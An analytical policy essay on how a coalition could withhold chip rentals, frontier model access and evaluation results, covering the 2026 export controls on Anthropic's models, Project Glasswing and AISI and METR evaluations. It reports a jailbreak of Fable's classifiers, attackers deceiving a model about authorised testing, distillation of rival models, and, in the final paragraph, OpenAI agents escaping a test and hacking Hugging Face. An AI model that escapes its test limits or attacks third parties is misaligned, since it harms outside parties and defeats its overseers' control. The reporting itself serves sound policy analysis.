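Customers can also split their work among data centres. A Chinese laboratory that wants 3,000 H100s could rent 600 at each of five sites with unconnected owners. Each site would stay below the threshold unless it had other Chinese customers, and no owner would see the laboratory's total. Splitting works well for answering users' questions, since each answer needs only a small group of chips. It is poorly suited to training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the connections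 between distant sites are slow. A laboratory could therefore move its everyday services to rented chips abroad and save its chips at home for training.

Providers can look for suspicious patterns without reading a customer's data. They know how many chips each account uses and for how long, and a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks. They could also spot several accounts that share a bank, an engineer or a set of internet addresses. But competing providers do not normally share customer records. A coalition could require them to report large rentals to a common office, which could add up each ultimate parent company's rentals across providers. The coalition would have to persuade providers that the office would not leak their customers' plans to rivals.

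### What the rule has done so far

Chinese developers appear to expect serious delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Another laboratory, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the restrictions could push the launch into 2027. That model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing rivals from training on their models' answers.

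Doubling the time between releases would less than double Moonshot's average lag behind the frontier. Suppose each new model is three months behind the leaders when it appears, roughly Raschka's estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the leaders improve steadily afterwards. With releases every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next model arrives, and averages six. With yearly releases, it grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine. Losing overseas computing would therefore add about three months to the average lag, or more if the new models were also weaker when they appeared.

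These predictions come from anonymous insiders and concern a complete loss of access, but the rule lets each data centre keep serving Chinese customers below the threshold, and BIS can grant licences above it. Chinese companies also have a motive to exaggerate the harm when talking to Washington and to play it down when talking to investors, so their private estimates may not be conclusive either. Release dates in 2027 will be better evidence.

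Suppliers have begun to withdraw. DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company, told its lenders in late November that it was ending its lease of 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 18 megawatts can power roughly 12,000 H100s, or 16 times the threshold. DayOne acted shortly after Washington put Megaspeed and its affiliates on a trade blacklist. It also hoped to sell shares in the United States, so it had a strong reason to avoid trouble there.

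The case also shows that ending a lease may not cut off computing, because the tenant may own the chips and move them to another building. The coalition can be sure of stopping the service only if the company that owns the chips cooperates.

Much of the cost falls on companies in Southeast Asia. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have approached American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though other things may have contributed to the fall. At the lower price, the owner of 10,000 fully rented chips would earn about $46 million less over a year. If capacity is now going unused, refusing Chinese customers costs these companies more than it did during the shortage, and they have more reason to accept a customer they have doubts about.

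Malaysia and its neighbours received nothing in return for this loss, and in the same rule BIS added licence requirements for their own chip purchases. A coalition that needs their help to check customers could offer them a reliable supply of chips or guaranteed business from members. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted alone. Companies in the region may therefore lose Chinese trade as well.

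The law firm Morrison Foerster has also criticised the rule, calling some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". It says companies should comment in particular on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the use of a restricted item over a network, whether the item is in the United States or abroad. The November rule works only through the movement of chips, and Cornelißen describes it as applying to deliveries to data centres outside the United States. It therefore seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips on American soil.

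The House of Representatives passed a version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. BIS issued its November rule without relying on the bill. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department cited its powers under a 2018 export law, which also allowed it to skip the usual notice and comment before the rule took effect.

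Other members of a coalition would need their own laws, because the American rule applies to a data centre in Japan or France only through the chips it buys. Such laws would let each member order its own cloud companies to refuse outsiders, so the coalition could keep withholding computing time even if the United States stopped enforcing its rule.

A coalition could adapt a clause from the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. The rule listed 18 places, including the United States, Japan, Taiwan and much of Western Europe. JD Supra explains that, for certain transactions, the final buyer had to promise not to transfer computing power outside the list, even by renting it out over the internet. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first chip left. The coalition could substitute its own list of members and add a country once that country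 had adopted the safety rules and shown that its cloud companies could identify outsiders.

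## Withholding access to frontier models

Most users reach a frontier model through servers that its developer controls, rather than by renting chips themselves. In June 2026 the US government tried to use this control to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic ended up switching both off for all its customers, including Americans.

### Forms of access

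A developer can let people benefit from a model in four main ways.

| | What the user gets | How the developer can refuse or limit it | Can the developer stop it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public service** | Answers, through an account that almost anyone can open | Block accounts, countries or kinds of request | Yes, by closing the account |
| **Vetted access** | Answers to some requests that the public service blocks | Turn down the applicant, or allow only certain uses | Yes, by removing the organization from the programme |
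| **Finished results** | The product of a fixed task, such as a repair for faulty software | Refuse to sell the tool, or narrow the task | Yes, by switching off the tool |
| **Copy of the weights** | The model itself | Refuse to hand it over | No |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two forms of the same underlying model, as Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. If the classifiers block a question about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations.

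A developer can therefore sell most of a model's abilities to anyone and withhold just one. A coalition that did the same would lose far less revenue than one that refused outsiders altogether. But classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it still expects users to find some jailbreaks, or ways around them.

Sharing a frontier model's finished results is safer than giving direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that runs Mythos 5 on a company's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask the model for anything else, such as a program that exploits one of the flaws. A coalition could offer outsiders a tool like this and reserve direct access for members.

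Model weights are the hardest form of access to control. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's classifiers, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. The US government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that models with published weights have escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after release.

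### The controls of June 2026

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

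Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Chip companies often receive such letters about customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter also departed from the BIS opinions that had left rented computing outside export law.

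*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might claim to control. Weights are plainly a technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect some of its employees and no ordinary users. Particular answers might count as technology if they helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. It is much less clear that merely using the model is an export.

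US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released them. A customer with employees in Canada sued on these grounds on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

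The letter did not explain the danger. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

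Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws listed in Amazon's report. The report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

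The comparison shows that Amazon's method gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, but not that Fable was harmless. Fable's underlying model is Mythos 5, which Anthropic ranks above every other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and a broader jailbreak might have unlocked those abilities. The government therefore had some reason to worry about the safeguards, but a much weaker reason to act on this particular report, and the controls did not apply to GPT-5.5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) points out that GPT-5.5 had completed the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network as an earlier version of Mythos, though in only one of ten attempts.

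In the terms used earlier, *S* was almost as large as *V* for anyone who wanted what the report described, so excluding them achieved little. A coalition that restricts one developer while that developer's competitors sell freely will also achieve little, because outsiders can get most of the same capabilities from the competitors.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that another part of the Commerce Department had assessed the model's risks, and that such letters did not need the usual review by other departments. He added that companies now knew that if they did not cooperate voluntarily, BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models.

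Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, in return for Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

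Washington had relaxed its restriction on the H200 chip for commercial reasons. This time it got promises about AI safety, which suggests that the threat of withdrawing access can change behaviour. But the promises came from an American company that was losing sales. Foreign governments did not have to do anything to get their citizens' access back, and nothing they could have done would have restored it.

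### Nationality tests and lists of members

The first letter required Anthropic to sort its users by nationality, which it had never recorded. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that opening an account takes little more than an email address and a form with no field for nationality. A user's IP address gives a rough location, but commercial software can disguise it. Nothing stopped an American from asking Fable a question and sending the answer to a foreigner.

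With more time, Anthropic could have asked users for passports. But it described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a check that was wrong about 1% of 100 million users would misjudge a million of them. Many people would also refuse to send identity documents to a chatbot company, including some citizens of member states.

Commerce solved the problem in Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, by attaching a list of approved organizations. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to any organization on the list, including that organization's foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. It then only had to recognize a limited number of named customers, which it could do by contract, rather than prove that millions of strangers were not foreign. A coalition could keep a similar list and let each member government nominate organizations and take responsibility for them.

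The list works only for vetted access. To keep a public service from outsiders, a coalition would have to rely on blocking countries and closing suspicious accounts. These measures would inconvenience outsiders but stop few determined ones.

Outsiders can get in even when a developer limits a model to a short list of users. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group in a private online forum gained access to the first version of Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Attackers can also lie about their purpose. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group the company linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming tool against about 30 organizations by telling the model that it was working for a security firm on authorized tests. In both cases the model stayed on Anthropic's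 servers, so the company could cut off the intruders' access once it knew about them.

The suspension also did lasting damage to the offer of access. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. A government considering joining a coalition for access to its models would have to value that access less because of the chance of another suspension. Publishing the grounds for suspension and setting a notice period would make access more valuable, with little downside except in an emergency.

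### Project Glasswing as a club

Anthropic had been running something like a club since early April, when it gave about 50 organizations a first version of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The members would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Most were American, and they included companies, banks and the National Security Agency. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was among the few foreign organizations given early access.

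At that stage, Anthropic still decided who could use Mythos, so other parts of the US government had to ask. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes agencies seeking access while the company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon.

By the end of April the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organizations. Officials feared that the company did not have enough computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use. This is Buchanan's crowding problem, with an existing member objecting to new ones. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the company was right, new members would not have slowed the others' use, and the only remaining reason to refuse them was to limit who had the model.

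European governments wanted access to Mythos. On 4 May, before a meeting of euro-area finance ministers, Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, said Europe had to "ensure our companies have access to these models" (The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026)). The EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, wanted companies and banks to be able to test their systems for the flaws that Mythos could find. They asked only to use the model for defence and did not ask for its weights.

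On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organization had to meet security requirements, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The new members reportedly included Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac 2026). Anthropic had also offered a place to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would be the first EU body to get one.

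Ten days later the export controls cut off everybody's access. On 26 June Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 to American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign partners had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed whom to admit next. When NATO's leaders met in Ankara in July, Washington was deciding which allies could use the most capable hacking models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*.

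ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September, for defensive purposes only. The talks had covered how to keep the access secure and, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, how far the American company could see into EU systems. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The British institute did not get it either, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, so being in the club no longer guaranteed access to its best model.

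Glasswing's conditions concerned each organization's security and the importance of its software, so a government could not get its companies admitted by regulating AI well. The EU, which has a detailed law on AI, waited five months for access. A coalition could make good regulation a condition, but both the developer and Washington would have to agree, since either could refuse an applicant that the other had approved.

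Some of Glasswing's benefits reached outsiders anyway. By early June its members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in software, and when a member repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer. A French hospital gets this protection without joining, but it gets no help with software that only French hospitals use, which is one reason European governments wanted access of their own.

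### OpenAI's tiers and the rollout of GPT-5.6

OpenAI built a similar system. In April it briefed US agencies and the Five Eyes allies (US intelligence partners Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it offered in tiers to vetted defenders. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 at the US government's request to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release within weeks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

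An executive order of 2 June had set out a voluntary version of this process, in which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licensing, but after the Anthropic letter, developers had good reason to treat the government's requests as mandatory.

In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security questions. It had just delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. In early September it began releasing Astra, at first to selected organizations. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates Astra as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. The company still deployed it broadly, with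 stronger restrictions.

Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic helped Europe. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still withholding its own, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber and Astra when it received Mythos 5 (Newman 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). OpenAI also helped NATO staff build and deploy AI agents in a November exercise (Tucker 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*).

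Europe could also withhold access to its market. The Commission said it would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers to enforce the EU's AI law began in August. A government with a large market can thus demand a model from a developer that wants to sell there, without joining a coalition, but smaller countries can't make the same threat.

### How soon outsiders catch up

An outsider that no American developer will serve can still download an open-weight model. Raschka estimates that open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, while Epoch AI estimates that they are six to seven months behind in cyber abilities. Comparisons with publicly available models can understate the gap. Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview about two months before the public got Fable 5, so an open model three months behind Fable 5 would be about five months behind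 what those members had.

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so as early as December 2026, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. In late June, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that China was getting closer to a competitor to Mythos, and that Chinese open-weight models rivalled Opus 4.8.

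Some of this catching up relies on the models that a coalition would withhold. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to its models. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000 at the $10 per million tokens that Moonshot charged for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even at ten times that price, this would be a trivial expense for a company that trains large models.

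In Gan's model, distillation raises *δ*, the share of the gap that a follower closes each month by copying. Cutting off a laboratory's accounts therefore stops it from training on the frontier model's answers as well as from using the model. But the laboratory keeps the answers it has already collected, so cutting it off late achieves less than cutting it off early. If the laboratory publishes its own model's weights, it also passes on what it learned to outsiders who never had an account.

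Copying in this way has limits. A student model learns only from the answers it receives, so if Fable's classifiers block a hacking question, the student learns nothing from it. The laboratory still needs chips to train on the answers. Developers can look for accounts that send unusually many questions, or questions that seem designed to cover a subject systematically, although a laboratory can spread its questions over thousands of accounts.

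Vetted members pose a different risk because they receive the answers that the classifiers withhold from everyone else. One member could undo much of the exclusion by training a model on those answers and sharing it. A coalition would have to forbid this and limit how many questions each member can ask. Sharing finished results is again safer, since a list of software repairs reveals much less about how the model works.

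### When a lag of a few months matters

Cyber defence is a race, so a delay of a few months can decide the outcome. Count time from the month when the first defenders receive a new model. Suppose that attackers get a comparable one in month *A*, that a particular defender gets it in month *D*, and that the defender then needs *T* months to find and repair its flaws. The defender is exposed for

$$E=\max(0,\;D+T-A)$$

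months. Take *A* as 6, the early end of Anthropic's forecast, and suppose that repairs take four months.

| Defender | Gets the model in month | Finishes repairs in month | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding member** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Ally admitted early** | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| **Ally admitted late** | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| **Outsider that waits for an open-weight model** | 6 | 10 | 4 |

An ally admitted in month 5, after waiting about as long as ENISA did, is only one month better off than an outsider that never applied. Admission in month 2 would have been worth four times as much. The example assumes that all flaws are equally dangerous. A defender that repairs the worst ones first would be safer than the table shows, but it would still want to start early.

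Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so *T* may be the largest number in the formula for many organizations. On 7 July the European Central Bank gave the banks it supervises four months to plan for attacks that use AI, according to Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*.

Early access to defensive tools is among the most attractive benefits a coalition could offer, but withholding it also endangers members, because banks and power grids are connected across borders and an attack on an outsider can spread. Members could reduce this risk by giving outsiders patches for software flaws that threaten everyone, while reserving early use of the model for states that follow the rules. Outsiders would then have less to lose by staying out, but they would still lack early access to the model to check their own software.

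For most other uses, a model from a few months ago is nearly as good. A ministry that translates documents or answers questions about pensions gains little from a better model once it has one that is good enough. Even where better models are more valuable, the loss from having older ones is often modest. Suppose that a country's firms could gain $10 billion a year from the newest models, and that progress raises this figure by 3% a month. If the firms are four months behind, they lose about 11% of this, or $1.1 billion a year. In the earlier invented example, joining the coalition had a net cost of $4 billion a year, so access to better models would not have been enough to persuade that state to join.

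The loss could be much larger for a country whose laboratories use AI to develop AI. Without access, they would start each round of research with weaker tools and might produce weaker models, which would put them further behind in the next round. These laboratories are also the most able to distil a competitor's model or build their own. Refusing them access may slow them down, but a government that is close to having its own frontier model will not make large concessions to use someone else's.

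## Sharing evaluation results and early testing access

Even a government that never uses a frontier model is affected by what companies and criminals do with it, so it wants to know what a new model can do, preferably before its release. Governments and private testers find out by running evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities and safeguards. A coalition could share evaluations among its members, but some parts of an evaluation are much easier than others to withhold from outsiders.

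### The parts of an evaluation

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest test of hacking ability. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and, unlike an earlier AISI simulation, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

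| Part | In this case | Can the holder keep it from outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| **Headline finding** | Two models broke into a well-defended network without human help | Only until someone publishes it |
| **Detailed evidence** | The record of what the models did at each step | Yes, unless a copy leaks |
| **The test itself** | The simulated network | Yes, and publishing it could spoil it |
| **Early access** | Use of a model before its release | Yes, but the developer decides who gets it |
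| **Testers' skill** | The experts who built the network and ran the models | Yes, because their time is limited |

Anyone can now use the headline finding. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience. A hospital in Brazil can follow that advice as easily as one in Leeds. AISI also published the main caveats. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Readers can find more detail in AISI's technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

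Keeping the finding secret would have achieved little, because outsiders could instead use scores published by the security firm Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A coalition can still give its members an evaluation's main finding early. AISI published its result nearly three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. A government that learned of such a result before the release would have had those months to prepare.

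Any number of testers can share a test, but it loses much of its value if developers can tune their models to it. It also becomes less useful as models improve. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, experts spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last for some time, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, once for about $50. Testers can no longer use it to tell which of OpenAI's best models is better at hacking, but they can still use it to tell when an open-weight model reaches the same level.

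### Evidence that only the testers saw

In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a very different evaluation to estimate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which nobody can measure from outside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

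METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It also guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

METR could freely publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

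The redacted evidence matters because the published range is wide. If a government's new rule takes a year to come into force, models will advance in that year by what used to take 16 months at METR's low figure, or three years at its high figure. A reader of the public version cannot judge which is more likely. Full access might not settle the question either, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

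METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. These disclosures do not cover evidence that a company never puts in its report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished tests and an internal survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes this but does not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

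Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive internal data, which let METR disagree with the company on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had much less evidence to judge by.

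A friendly government's parliament has no special claim to this evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the METR report. On 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the redacted material, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

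Coalition members would want Anthropic to guard evidence about what makes AI research faster, because it would help an outside laboratory catch up. But they would also want someone they trust to read it. Giving a few inspectors from member states confidential access would meet both needs, if the company agreed.

### Who gets to test a model early

Developers decide who tests most unreleased models, and the testers' legal positions differ.

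| Tester | Basis for access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Developers' voluntary cooperation | A developer can decline |
| **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** | Voluntary agreements, with export controls in the background | The agreements promise nothing to allies |
| **EU AI Office** | The EU's AI law | The power covers models on the EU market, so testing may come after release |
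| **Private testers such as METR and Irregular** | Agreements with each developer | The developer may control what they publish |

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart jointly tested a model from each company.

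Anthropic expanded its side of the arrangement on 30 June 2026, the day Washington lifted the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic made four commitments:

- It will give "designated government partners" early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its own staff will help with the tests.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its new safeguards for testing, and send the government its reports on attackers before publishing them.
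- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary standard of security and evaluation for the whole industry.

Anthropic made these promises to the US government, which had just shown that it could shut down the company's best products. Britain has no comparable power over an American developer. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, and Ruberry (2026) reports fears in Britain that testing frontier models would be left to Washington alone, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. On 3 December a British minister told MPs that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). Both can be true, because AISI can test the models that other developers submit. But a government that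 joined a coalition for early warnings would still miss warnings about models from one of the most important developers.

States can promise early testing only if developers agree to it or the law requires it. A coalition could ask each developer to sign an agreement that names the coalition's testers, including those from states that join later. It could also require early testing of any model sold in the members' markets. The EU already has part of this power. Its AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, including the source code, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Small countries, which lack the EU's bargaining power, could make the same demand together.

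Washington could also order American developers to give the coalition's testers access, if Congress gave it the power. Other members would then depend on Washington's goodwill, as they already do for chips.

### The network of institutes

Governments have had a forum for sharing test methods since November 2024, when ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is based on a mission statement instead of a treaty and cannot require a developer to hand over a model.

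The members have run several joint tests, mainly to find out whether different institutes would get the same answer:

- **Late 2024.** The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its ability to stick to a given text, and in several languages. Small differences in how they set up the tests changed the scores.
- **Early 2025.** Members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, on requests involving crime, privacy and copyright. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also had to check the AI systems they used for grading, which sometimes disagreed with human graders.
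- **Mid-2025.** Members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, on fraud, leaks of sensitive data and hacking. Results varied with settings such as the number of attempts allowed. The testers also learned more by reading what an agent had done than by checking only whether it had succeeded.

These exercises were useful, but they gave members little that outsiders could not get. Anyone could already download the models in the first two tests, and the institutes published what they found. Kenya's participation helped get Kiswahili onto the list, but the results are also available to Tanzania, where most people speak the language, even though it did not join.

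Members mainly gain practice. Their staff learn to run difficult tests alongside more experienced colleagues, see the mistakes that published reports leave out, and help choose the methods that others will use. For a country with no institute of its own, this may be worth more than any single result. But experienced testers have little time to spare. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time, so 20 people each working 44 weeks a year could complete about 32 such assessments annually, with no time left to train anyone. A coalition could charge its richer members for training and give it free to poorer ones that follow the rules. It could not take the training back from a state that later left, although the skills would lose value as models and tests changed.

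### What the Paris Call promises

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, gives the network a role but makes its benefits even more public. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, for a total of nine states and nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

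The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository that could include test tools and results. The declaration also suggests the network could make methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions. This should make AI safer, but it gives no government a reason to sign, because states that stay out can use the same repository.

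In the declaration, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. This wording leaves each company largely as free as before to choose its testers. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

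Incident alerts would be easier to reserve for members, because an alert is most useful in its first hours. The reason governments want these alerts became clear in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked the British government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

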